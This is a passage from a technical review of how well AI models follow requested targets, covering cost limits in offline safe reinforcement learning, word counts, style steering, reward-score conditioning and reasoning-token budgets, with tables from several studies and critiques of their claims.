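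They also checked whether CDT would do as well if it aimed for a lower cost. In Car-Circle, lowering its target to 70% of the limit reduced the normalised cost from 0.90 to 0.61. In the MetaDrive task with a medium road and average traffic, the same change helped little because CDT hardly responded to the target. Its cost fell only from 1.92 to 1.85, whereas B2R achieved 0.63.

The main results come from a separate B2R model for each limit, so they don't test whether one policy can follow different requests. To get a policy for several limits, Su and colleagues filter and relabel the data once per limit and train on the combined set. An episode that cost 6 then appears three times, labelled 10, 20 and 40. They tested this version on three tasks, with these average costs:

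| Task | Limit 10 | Limit 20 | Limit 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy road, sparse traffic | 4.8 | 22.4 | 28.0 |
| BallCircle | 9.0 | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| AntVelocity | 7.3 | 10.6 | 12.8 |

In the MetaDrive task, the policy's cost was about half the limit at the tightest setting but over the limit at the middle one. In BallCircle and AntVelocity, the achieved cost rose much more slowly than the limit. The relabelling probably causes this, because the examples for a limit of 40 include every episode that also qualified for 10. In BallCircle, raising the limit from 20 to 40 increased the cost by 0.4 points and the reward from 0.71 to 0.73. In AntVelocity, the reward was already close to 1 at the lowest limit, so a higher cost could add little.

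B2R depends on having enough safe episodes. With a limit of 10 and 5% of the safe episodes, its normalised cost was 2.50 in BallCircle and 2.37 in DroneCircle. With 20%, it stayed within the limit in both. Su and colleagues describe this as graceful degradation, but in the MetaDrive task with a medium road and average traffic, the cost rose with more data, from 0.33 with 5% to 2.57 with 20%. With so little data, the outcome seems to depend heavily on which episodes remain.

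The paper also offers a theoretical guarantee, which provides little support in practice:

P(cost ≤ κ) ≥ 1 − exp(−(δ − σH)² / (2HC²))

Here δ is a safety margin, σ is the average error in predicting a step's cost, H is the number of steps and C is the highest possible cost per step. The theorem assumes that the policy's planned cost is already at least δ/2 below the limit, which is much of what an operator would want to find out. For an episode of 200 steps that cost at most 1 each, a 95% guarantee requires δ − σH to be at least 34.6. The same theorem puts the expected cost at least that far below the limit, so with a limit of 20 the expected cost would have to be negative. The printed proof also has a gap, because it only shows that the cost stays below κ + δ/2, which is above the limit.

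### Adding a penalty for cost

Bai and colleagues keep the original labels and all the episodes. Their method, RCDT, changes the training objective in three ways. For each step, the policy minimises

−W × log π(recorded action | inputs) − η × Q + λ × C

Q and C are two other networks' estimates of the reward and cost that will follow the policy's own action, and η and λ are weights. W is a weight for the whole episode:

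W = exp(α × episode return) × sigmoid(γ × (c − episode cost))

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α and γ control how strongly the weight responds to return and cost. An episode whose cost equals the reference level c gets a factor of 0.5. Episodes with much lower cost get a factor close to 1, and those with much higher cost get a factor close to 0. Unsafe episodes therefore lose influence gradually as their cost rises, whereas B2R deletes them.

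The weight λ adapts during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + β × (estimated cost − κ))

If the estimated cost is above κ, the penalty grows by an amount that depends on the step size β. If it is below κ, the penalty shrinks. The method therefore depends again on an absolute cost estimate, which Liu and colleagues consider hard to get right from offline data. The estimate is also an average, across all steps in the episodes, of the cost still to come. If costs accrue evenly, that average is only about half of an episode's total. Tuning may compensate for this, since Bai and colleagues treat κ as a reference level that can be adjusted for each dataset, but κ is not a guaranteed ceiling.

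An operator can still enter any limit when using the policy. However, κ stays the same during training whatever the episode's cost label, so the penalty pushes the policy towards lower-cost actions whether the requested cost is 20 or 80. RCDT also uses the same reward term as QT, which followed requested returns poorly. RCDT might therefore respond weakly to the requested cost too. The published results are averaged over three limits, so we can't tell from them whether it does.

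On average, RCDT did better than the retrained CDT on both reward and cost in all three simulators. The largest gain was in MetaDrive, where the reward rose from 0.40 to 0.69 and the normalised cost fell from 0.95 to 0.71. To test the penalty's effect, Bai and colleagues removed it and kept the other two changes. In a swimming task, the normalised cost was 0.82 without the penalty and 0.46 with it, at the same reward. CDT was already safe on all three tasks in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the penalty can make an unsafe policy safe.

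RCDT did better than CDT on some poor datasets. When only the 60% of HalfCheetah episodes with the lowest returns remained, CDT's normalised cost rose to 1.64 and RCDT's rose to 0.75.

### The tasks that remain unsafe

RCDT was safe on 29 of the 34 tasks in its comparison, which leaves out the four button-pressing tasks. The table lists every task on which B2R or RCDT had an average normalised cost above 1. The CDT figures come from Bai and colleagues' comparison.

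| Task | CDT | B2R | RCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 2.01 | 0.68 | 1.78 |
| CarGoal2 | 1.61 | 0.66 | 1.62 |
| CarCircle1 | 1.78 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| CarCircle2 | 3.45 | 1.90 | 2.46 |
| AntCircle | 1.54 | 1.36 | 1.19 |

B2R's safety on the two goal tasks came with lower rewards of 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.61 and 0.48 for RCDT. RCDT also faced the harder test, because it used one policy for all three limits while B2R had a separate model for each.

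Both methods fail on the same three circling tasks, and both do worse than CDT on CarCircle1. Su and colleagues attribute the failures to the data, because the high-reward episodes in these tasks are also the high-cost ones, and too few examples show the precise control needed to stay inside the boundary.

Some of RCDT's safe verdicts are also doubtful. Its normalised cost, averaged over three limits, is 0.99 on PointCircle2, PointPush2 and CarGoal1. On each task, either all three normalised costs were between about 0.96 and 1, or the policy broke at least one limit. The second seems more likely, given how unevenly CDT and B2R behaved across limits.

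An operator who wants no violations might prefer a method that doesn't depend on the size of the cost limit. Bai and colleagues tested one, FISOR, which searches for the largest set of situations that the data show to be safe and trains the policy to stay inside it. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, FISOR had an average normalised cost of only 0.03 and a reward of 0.39, compared with RCDT's reward of 0.63. But on PointCircle1 and PointCircle2, where RCDT passed, FISOR's costs were 15 and 18 times the limit.

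## Testing text requests: length, style and quality scores

Length is the easiest outcome to check in text, because a program can count the words. Models still miss simple length requests, and how often they miss depends heavily on the wording of the request.

### Exact word counts

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, gave thirteen models 100 short tasks, each with a required answer length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They phrased the requirement in several ways that mean the same thing and collected three answers for each phrasing. A program then counted every word of the visible output, including any heading or introduction. These are the results for the eleven models other than Gemini:

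| Wording | Answers with the exact count | Mean error in words |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% | 0.67 |
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% | 0.71 |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% | 0.83 |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% | 0.91 |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% | 1.00 |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% | 2.96 |

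With the plain wording, about half the answers had the wrong length. The mean error includes the correct answers; without them, the average miss was about 1.4 words. The plain wording therefore works fairly well for someone who can tolerate an extra word or two. With the last wording, the average miss was about 4 words, on answers that should have had at most 12.

The double negative in the first row did as well as the plain instruction, so negative phrasing doesn't explain the differences. In a further test on nine models, the plain wording succeeded 54.9% of the time. A longer positive sentence reduced this to 48.2%, and a positive sentence that gave the number at the end reduced it to 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for the worst wording in the table. The models could behave quite differently even when human readers agreed unanimously that a wording asked for an exact count.

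The wording of the instruction can also decide which model looks best. When Zhan and colleagues switched from the plain instruction to "Use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Of the model pairs with a clear order under both wordings, 24.1% reversed order. A company choosing a model for short product descriptions should therefore test it with the exact instruction its software will send. The test may also understate what some models can do, because GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off and so could not draft an answer and count the words before replying.

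### A cap of 1,000 words

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They mainly studied which arguments the models emphasise, but they also varied the length limit. The prompt asked for "no more than" 50, 100, 150, 200 or 1,000 words, or gave no limit. Each model answered each question five times at every setting. The table gives the mean word count for four of the six settings.

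| Model | Cap 50 | Cap 200 | Cap 1,000 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 190 | 881 | 422 |
| Kimi K3 | 48 | 190 | 732 | 441 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 146 | 612 | 393 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44 | 168 | 587 | 382 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 43 | 163 | 571 | 373 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 185 | 504 | 268 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 41 | 143 | 442 | 317 |
| Grok 4 | 36 | 107 | 280 | 181 |

Every mean length is below its cap, so by this measure all eight models respect the limit. But staying under a cap doesn't show that a model can match a target length. A user who enters 1,000 because they want about 1,000 words would get an average of 881 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 280 from Grok 4.

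All eight models wrote more as the cap rose, so each has a perfect rank correlation between cap and length, but the slopes are very different. Between caps of 200 and 1,000, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 86 more words for every 100 added to the cap, and Grok 4 wrote 22 more.

Even the result on limits is weaker than it looks, because the study reports only mean lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 49 words under a cap of 50, so some answers must have gone over unless their length hardly varied. A developer whose text field cuts off after 50 words would need to know what share of answers exceed that length. Grok 4, which averaged 36 words, might well be the safer choice.

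The last two columns show that every model wrote more with a cap of 1,000 words than with no cap, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1. This is surprising because no model averaged more than 441 words without a cap, so the cap should have made little difference. The models apparently treat the number partly as a hint about the length the user wants. A developer who adds a generous cap to avoid high costs could double the length of the typical answer.

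Differences in length can also distort comparisons of content. Under the cap of 1,000, Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 8.7 percentage points more of the standard arguments on each question than Grok 4 did. The gap was much smaller among answers of similar actual length, and Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan attribute the original gap mainly to length.

### Long documents

A request can also set a minimum, so that only falling short is a violation. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests for documents such as a novel with a given number of chapters and a minimum number of words in each. The requests ranged from 5 to 500 chapters, and the longest required about 100,000 words. As the required length grew, every model fell far short of it.

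On a task with 100 sections, GPT-4o mini wrote 959 words on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 176. The required length, inferred from the published accuracy scores, was about 20,000 words. Most of the shortfall came from missing sections, since GPT-4o mini stopped after 7 on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 2. GPT-4o mini's sections averaged about 137 words, so 100 of them would have come to nearly 14,000.

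He and colleagues ran every prompt five times to see how much the length varied. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the standard deviation was only 1.9% of the mean, because it stopped at almost the same point every time. They warn against mistaking this consistency for reliability. For LongWriter-8B, a model fine-tuned to write long texts, the standard deviation was at worst slightly larger than the mean, so one run's length would be almost useless for predicting the next.

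Their accuracy score uses only the mean length, so it ignores this variation:

accuracy = 1 − |mean length − required length| / required length, or 0 if this is negative

The formula also penalises documents that are longer than required, which the instruction allows.

The paper also proposes a remedy, GLoBo, which requires no retraining. It changes the probabilities of certain tokens while the model writes, particularly those associated with known ways of failing. GLoBo raised the base model's mean output length by 148% and reduced the variation by 69%. An increase of that size would turn 1,000 words into about 2,500, still far short of 20,000. The models tested are several generations old, and newer ones may write much more before they stop.

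### Style as a position in a space

Style is harder to measure than length, and a request to change one property of a text can change others too. A user who asks for a more difficult text may get one that is also more formal. Chang and colleagues built their steerability study around this problem. They score each text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, using a fixed formula for each. Reading difficulty, for example, depends on sentence length and the number of syllables per word. They scale each score so that most ordinary texts fall between 0 and 1.

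A text is then a point in a four-dimensional space. Write z₀ for the original text, z* for the requested one and ẑ for the model's version. The steering error is the straight-line distance between request and result, ‖z* − ẑ‖. It has two parts:

miscalibration = (size of the error along the requested direction) / ‖z* − z₀‖

side effects = (size of the error at right angles to that direction) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

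The first formula divides by the change the user requested, and the second by the change the model made. Chang and colleagues call the second measure orthogonality.

Suppose a text starts at 0.4 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.8 with no change in formality. The model returns a text at 0.7 for both. Difficulty is 0.1 short of the target, and the requested change was 0.4, so the miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Formality also rose by 0.3. The total movement was √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, so the side-effect score is 0.3/0.42 ≈ 0.71. The result would look fairly good if only difficulty were tested.

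The main test used 64 source texts from news articles, social media, novels, and film and television summaries, with 32 requests for each text. Each request changed three of the four properties. The prompts contained no numbers. They used "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5, and no modifier in between. Because "slightly" doesn't specify an exact number, Chang and colleagues sorted both requests and results into the same coarse bands before scoring them. The study therefore tests the direction and rough size of a change, but not whether a model could hit a formality of exactly 0.6.

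The tests covered GPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini, and models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random guesses. Larger models were better calibrated. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Side effects hardly improved with size. The best model's median score was 0.718. The score is the sine of the angle between the requested and the actual change, so 0.718 means the text moved at about 46 degrees to the requested direction. The invented example above, at 45 degrees, is about as good as the best model's typical result.

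Part of the problem is that more difficult writing is usually also more formal. When asked only for a more difficult text, Llama 3.3 70B also made it more formal. Requests that broke this pattern, such as more difficult but less formal, had a median error of 0.535, compared with 0.404 for requests that followed it. The formulas allow such combinations, since a casual text can have long sentences and long words.

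### Why choosing among several attempts helped

Chang and colleagues reworded the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B in several ways. They told the model how to change each property, asked it to explain its edits, or told it to leave everything else alone. The best combination reduced miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, about the level of the 70B model, but the side effects remained severe under every wording.

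They then tried best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes several versions and the one with the lowest steering error is kept. With four versions, the small model reached a median error of 0.404, lower than the best single-attempt result from a larger model, GPT-4.1's 0.429. So the small model can produce rewrites with few side effects, but it rarely does. Best-of-N sampling searches the model's usual range of answers for an unusually good one, while a new prompt still gives the user only one draw from that range.

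The search is inefficient, since doubling the number of versions never lowered the median error by more than 0.031. It also requires a way to score each version against the requested position. A word count or readability formula can do this automatically, but a user who wants a text to be "warmer" has no such formula. Some of the gain also comes from selection alone, because the lowest of four errors can't be higher than the first.

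Training the model to produce such rewrites directly worked better, at least on a simpler task. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, with a penalty based on the steering error. They used only difficulty and formality, and each request changed one of the two. The table gives mean scores on new texts.

| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
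| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 versions | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

One attempt by the trained model was better than the best of 128 by the untrained model, but the improvement came entirely from calibration, and side effects became slightly worse. The untrained model had an unfair advantage on side effects because it copied the source text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, which the trained model never did, and an unchanged text has no side effects.

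Chang and colleagues also report that training made the two properties more independent. Before training, the score for side effects (unwanted changes) was 0.114 higher for requests that went against the usual pattern than for requests that followed it. After training, the gap was only 0.005. It closed mainly because the score for requests that followed the pattern rose from 0.216 to 0.322. The score for requests that went against it hardly changed, from 0.330 to 0.317.

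The penalty had to cover both parts of the error, side effects and miscalibration. When it covered only side effects, the model almost eliminated them (0.025), but miscalibration rose to 1.463. A model can avoid side effects by hardly changing the text. When the penalty covered only miscalibration, side effects rose to 0.366.

### Several requirements at once

Real requests often combine a length with other requirements. In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions*, Nishida and Ishiguro (2026) asked models to describe a photograph in one sentence with basic or advanced vocabulary, simple or complex grammar, and either 10–14 or 20–24 words. A description succeeded only if it met all three requirements and followed the required format.

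Their training method resembles hindsight labelling with a filter. A large model wrote several descriptions for each photograph and combination of requirements, and a program kept those that met every rule. Smaller models then learned to imitate them. On 100 new photographs, this doubled the success rate or better:

| Model size | Prompt only | After imitation training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 24.5% | 48.1% |
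| 8 billion | 24.3% | 49.1% |
| 32 billion | 19.1% | 50.8% |

Without the training, the smallest model scored 45.1% when the best of four attempts was chosen (best-of-N sampling). This was close to the trained model's score, but it took more time than a single attempt by the trained model. A second stage of training, on pairs of descriptions in which one met every rule and the other broke exactly one, added 0.6 to 3.4 points.

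Larger models were not better at meeting the length requirement. In an earlier test that allowed two words either side of the range, the untrained models met it in 87.2%, 76.6% and 53.1% of cases, from smallest to largest. After training, all three were at about 97%. The remaining failures came mostly from vocabulary, which the trained models got right only 61% to 64% of the time. The experiment used only two settings for each property, so it can show that the text changes in the right direction, but not that it would follow a finer scale.

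The number of requirements matters too. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave fifteen models between one and twelve requirements that a program could check, such as a number of paragraphs, a forbidden letter or a word count between 40 and 60. Averaged over the models, the pass rate for each requirement followed a simple formula:

pass rate with k requirements ≈ 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

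When given eight requirements, models met each one about 41% of the time, but met all eight in only 5.7% of cases. GPT-5.5 did best, and the rate at which it met every requirement first fell below 50% at seven requirements. Twelve of the fifteen models first fell below 50% at three or fewer.

Vasileva found that failures on different requirements were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067, and concluded that the chance of complete success is roughly the product of the separate rates. Multiplying the average rate of 41% across eight requirements gives less than 0.1%, but the observed rate of complete success was 5.7%. This is probably because the average mixes strong and weak models, and the strong ones account for most of the complete successes. The rule is still a useful warning for a single model. If a model meets each of five requirements 90% of the time, it will meet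 all five only about 59% of the time.

Many failures were near misses, such as 48 words where the prompt asked for 50. The pass rate fell fastest for requirements a model has to keep track of as it writes, and hardly fell for simple choices such as including a particular word. Asking for a plan first made no difference. Letting the model correct its answer, or choosing the best of five attempts, allowed it to handle one or two more requirements.

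### Scores in front of the text

Helpfulness and toxicity can't be measured by counting, so developers rely on ratings from people or from a reward model, which is trained to predict people's ratings. They can use these scores for hindsight labelling, as CTRL did with star ratings.

Quark (2022) was an early method of this kind for language models. It sorts a model's own outputs into bands by score, puts a special token for the band in front of each output, and trains the model on the result. It then repeats this with new outputs. *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes Quark's training goal as the highest band. SteerLM (2023) used scores for several qualities at once, and Rewards-in-Context (2024) put several reward scores into the prompt.

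In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained a SteerLM model on a larger scale. About 1,000 people rated responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model learned to predict these ratings and labelled 100,000 conversations. A language model then trained on those conversations, with the five scores as an extra input.

SteerLM doesn't explicitly make the model's responses match the requested scores, a weakness it shares with other hindsight labelling methods. SteerLM 2.0 adds a stage in which the model responds to a request and a reward model judges the response.

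The stage starts from an ideal model, given by the same Bayes formula that describes perfect hindsight training. For a prompt x, a response y and requested scores a,

ideal(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) × P(y | x)

P(y | x) is the probability that an ordinary language model, trained without scores, gives this response. P(a | x, y) is the probability that the response deserves the requested scores. The reward model outputs only a single number for each quality, so Wang and colleagues spread it out into a probability distribution. A predicted helpfulness of 3, for example, becomes a distribution centred on 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.35. Training then works as follows:

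1. The original SteerLM model writes ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, with the requested scores as input.
2. The program computes how much weight the ideal model would give to each of the ten. The weights, w, add up to 1.
3. It computes the corresponding weights, b, for the model in training.
4. Training raises the probability of each response in proportion to w − b, and lowers it where the difference is negative.

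If two responses have ideal weights of 0.7 and 0.3 but the model in training gives them 0.5 each, training makes the first more likely and the second less likely until the weights agree. Wang and colleagues ran the whole procedure twice. One limitation is that the ideal weights always add up to 1, so training can reinforce the closest of ten responses even when all ten are far from the requested scores.

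### What the SteerLM results leave open

Wang and colleagues always requested 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for complexity and verbosity, both in this stage and in the evaluation. On MT-Bench, a test of conversations with several instructions, the score rose from 8.17 for the original method to 8.28 after two rounds. On two other tests of helpfulness, it stayed about the same or fell slightly. These tests measure quality, and no results compare requested and achieved scores at several levels, so it is unknown whether SteerLM 2.0 follows requests more closely than SteerLM.

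The simplest check would be to request each verbosity level from 0 to 4 and count the characters in the responses. The only published figure is an average of 1,472 characters at a verbosity of 2. Wang and colleagues may have come close to having the data for a fuller test, because they used SteerLM models with randomly chosen scores to generate some of the responses that people rated. Comparing the requested scores with those ratings would have shown how achieved quality varied with requested quality, with people as independent judges.

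Helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94 in the data, so very few responses are helpful but incorrect, or the reverse. This leaves a model with almost no examples of a 4 in one and a 1 in the other. Verbosity is nearly uncorrelated with helpfulness, at 0.06, so a model has a better chance of learning to vary length without losing quality.

A requested score is also only as precise as the ratings behind it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between raters, the final agreement was 0.79 for helpfulness, 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for coherence. If people disagree about whether a response deserves a 2 or a 3, no model can reliably deliver a 2. The same score can also mean different things in different datasets. With the earlier HelpSteer data, the default request for verbosity was 4. Responses in the new data were about three times as long, and Wang and colleagues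 got better answers by requesting a 2.

### Asking for at least a given score

Li and colleagues changed the labels so that a request specifies a minimum score. They sort the training responses into five bands by score. A response in the third band counts as an example of "at least band 1", "at least band 2" and "at least band 3", instead of only band 3 as in the usual scheme. They also replace the special token with a request in words, such as "Generate a response with a non-toxicity score greater than 0.85". Requesting a minimum is close to Schmidhuber's early idea of a command to obtain more than a given reward.

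They tested four versions on a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and compared them with ordinary fine-tuning on the best quarter of the data. The toxicity column shows the score of the most toxic of five responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts, so lower is better. The code column measures how efficient the programs are, and a program that fails its tests scores 0.

| Training | Toxicity | Code efficiency |
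|---|---|---|
| Best quarter of the data, no request | 0.139 | 0.563 |
| Exact band, special token | 0.134 | 0.650 |
| Exact band, in words | 0.129 | 0.662 |
| Minimum, special token | 0.125 | 0.676 |
| Minimum, in words | 0.115 | 0.714 |

Minimum labels improve the scores even though all these scores come from requests for the highest level, where the two schemes use the same responses because "in the top band" and "at least the top band" mean the same thing. A perfectly trained model would therefore behave identically under both schemes. The improvement must come from what the model learns at the other levels and carries over to the highest one, as Li and colleagues also explain.

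That carry-over can also do harm. They removed every request below the median score before training. When they put those requests back, toxicity rose from 0.115 to 0.156, which was worse than with no request. If the model kept the levels separate, examples for low requests wouldn't affect its answer to a high one. Removing them makes sense for someone who always wants the best response, but it leaves the model with no training on the lower half of the scale.

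The number of levels also matters. When the labels gave the exact score to two decimal places, code efficiency dropped from 0.662 to 0.506, which Li and colleagues attribute to having too few examples of each value. Five levels are therefore easier to learn than a hundred, but they make requests less precise.

Li and colleagues varied the request in one experiment, but only upwards, multiplying the highest training threshold by factors from 1.04 to 1.24. Performance improved slightly at first and then declined. They describe these thresholds as interpolated, but all of them lie above the training range. They do not plot results for requests in the middle of the scale. For toxicity, the same scoring service supplied both the training labels and the test results, so even a good match would partly reflect agreement with that service.

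### Labels during pretraining

All these methods add scores to a model that has already learned to write without them. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) add the labels during pretraining, when a model first learns language from a large body of text. Their model, Mancelle-3B, has a separate input for properties of the text it is about to write. Information flows from this input to the part that writes, but not back, so the text cannot overwrite the request.

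The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks another language model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or style. Castillo and colleagues combine these features into 844 units. For each stretch of about 256 tokens, they tell the model that some units are present and others absent, and leave the rest unspecified.

Like a Decision Transformer, such a model might ignore its label and rely on the preceding text. Castillo and colleagues therefore splice together segments of different documents, which makes the preceding text less predictive and the label more useful. They report that their model, Mancelle-3B, can be steered more strongly than Pythia-2.8B, a comparable older model, and about as strongly as Qwen2.5-3B, despite training on less than 5% as much data. Mancelle-3B was also much better than both at following the request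 when an adversary tried to override it through the prompt.

A user can ask this model for text with or without a property, but can't specify how much of it. The program measures how strongly each unit is active in a stretch of text but records only whether the value is above zero, so a paragraph that mentions a subject once gets the same label as one entirely about that subject. The experiments therefore can't show whether a model trained this way would follow requests for intermediate levels. Testing that would require training on labels that keep the measured strength, then requesting several different values.

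## Testing limits on how long a model reasons

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers charge for these reasoning tokens like any other output, often without showing them to the user. The tokens also take time, because the model produces them one by one and runs its whole network again for each (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*).

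A user's waiting time can cost more than the tokens. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) values that time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. On one set of programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol at its second-highest setting cost $1.24 per task in fees and $4.62 with the waiting included. The second figure assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting.

A user can limit the reasoning by asking for a number of tokens or by choosing a named effort level, such as low or high. All the measures used so far work with a requested number, but those that subtract the requested value from the result don't work with a named level. The model is expected only to reason more at "high" than at "low", so a tester can only check whether the token count rises from level to level on the same problems.

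### A number in the prompt

*Inference for Reasoning Models* tested two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, at three token budgets. Qwen3-30B-A3B is larger but uses only part of its network for each token. When asked for 256 tokens, the lowest budget, Qwen3-8B used 433. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, and the results are averages over five runs.

| Model | Requested | Used | Accuracy |
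|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | 96.7% |

Both models used more tokens than the lowest budget and fewer than the highest. The book attributes this to a tendency towards a reasoning length that depends on the problem. Raising the requested budget by 768 tokens still increased use by 302 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 168 for the larger model.

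The prompt asked the models to stay under the stated number of tokens, so using 735 out of 1,024 is not an error. The 1,024-token limit worked fairly well for Qwen3-8B, which exceeded it on 15.7% of problems, but the model exceeded the 256-token limit on 82.5%. Users would most want the lower limit to work, since a limit that the model would rarely reach anyway saves very few tokens.

Raising the reasoning budget hardly changed accuracy, and the differences were within the variation between runs.

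As the book acknowledges, two models from one family on one easy benchmark can't establish a general law. The specific numbers are the least likely to carry over. A request for 1,024 tokens made the models undershoot here, but a model would probably overshoot it on a problem that normally takes 5,000. Flat accuracy is also to be expected on problems that both models nearly always solve. The pull toward a model's usual length is more likely to be general, because ordinary training doesn't necessarily teach a model to count its own tokens. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) likewise reports that a budget in the prompt can't reliably enforce a limit, and instead ends the reasoning from outside the model.

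In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) found a similar pattern with a different kind of request. Kraishan gave models 30 short business decisions and set the limit through a parameter of OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many developers' models. The table shows the mean number of reasoning tokens.

| Model | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
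| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (thinking version) | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Claude never exceeded its limit. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the limit of 1,024 tokens in 79% of calls and Qwen3 in 52%. OpenRouter's documentation doesn't say what happens to the limit for open models such as DeepSeek-R1, so it may never have reached them. For OpenAI's models, OpenRouter converts a token limit into an effort level, which explains why GPT-5.1 did the same amount of reasoning under three different limits. A user who relies on such a parameter has to test the whole chain of services, since any of them can drop or change it.

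### Training a model to reach a length

L1, the model of Aggarwal and Welleck, learned to follow a requested length by being rewarded for it. The training went as follows:

1. They started from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters that could already reason about mathematics, and 40,000 problems with known answers.
2. To each problem they added a requested length, drawn at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens.
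3. The model wrote several solutions to the same problem, and a program scored each one with the exact-length reward, which deducts 0.0003 points per token of difference from the request.
4. Training made the solutions with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. After 700 steps, this produced L1-Exact.
5. Another 120 steps, with the reward for staying under a maximum, produced L1-Max.

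A correct answer earns a higher reward than a wrong one in nearly every case. If the request is for 500 tokens, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, while a wrong answer of exactly 500 tokens scores 0. The wrong answer would score higher only if the correct one missed the requested length by more than 3,333 tokens.

Aggarwal and Welleck tested requests for 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. They also trained a copy of L1-Exact for 500 more steps. These are the errors as a share of the requested length:

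| Task | Mean error | RMSE | Mean error, longer training | RMSE, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

The paper emphasises the 3% figure, but that figure compares the requested length with the average over a whole dataset, so long and short answers cancel out. The RMSE better shows how far a single answer is likely to miss. For a request of 1,024 tokens, 18.4% is about 190 tokens. That error is still far smaller than the prompted Qwen3 models' error, though the two tests used different problems.

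The model trained only on mathematics, and its length control carried over only partly to other subjects. On general knowledge questions, it missed the requested length by the most when asked for the longest reasoning, where more reasoning is of little use. After training, the problem itself still seems to influence how long the model reasons, though less than before. The extra 500 training steps reduced the RMSE for length on all three kinds of task, but slightly lowered accuracy at long lengths.

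Length affected accuracy on hard problems, unlike on GSM8K. When asked for 1,024 tokens, L1-Exact solved 12.3% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong school students. It solved 22.5% in the main test, presumably at the longest setting. In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked for 512 tokens and got the wrong answer because it added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600. With 3,600 tokens, it got the correct sum, 291,600. One example isn't enough to establish that the short budget caused the error, but words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in long solutions as in short ones.

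Length control barely reduced accuracy. L1-Exact scored about 1% lower on average than the same model trained without length requests. L1-Max matched that model, often with far fewer tokens than L1-Exact, because it can stop early on easy problems. L1-Max is more relevant for a user with a fixed budget, but the paper gives no compliance rate for it.

### Reminders of the remaining budget

L1 is given the requested length once, at the start, and has to track its own progress. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds reminders. A program inserts a special marker into the text each time the model has used another eighth of its budget, so with a budget of 2,000 tokens, a marker appears every 250 tokens. This is a coarse version of the countdown in a Decision Transformer. Because the markers stand for fractions, the same eight work for every budget.

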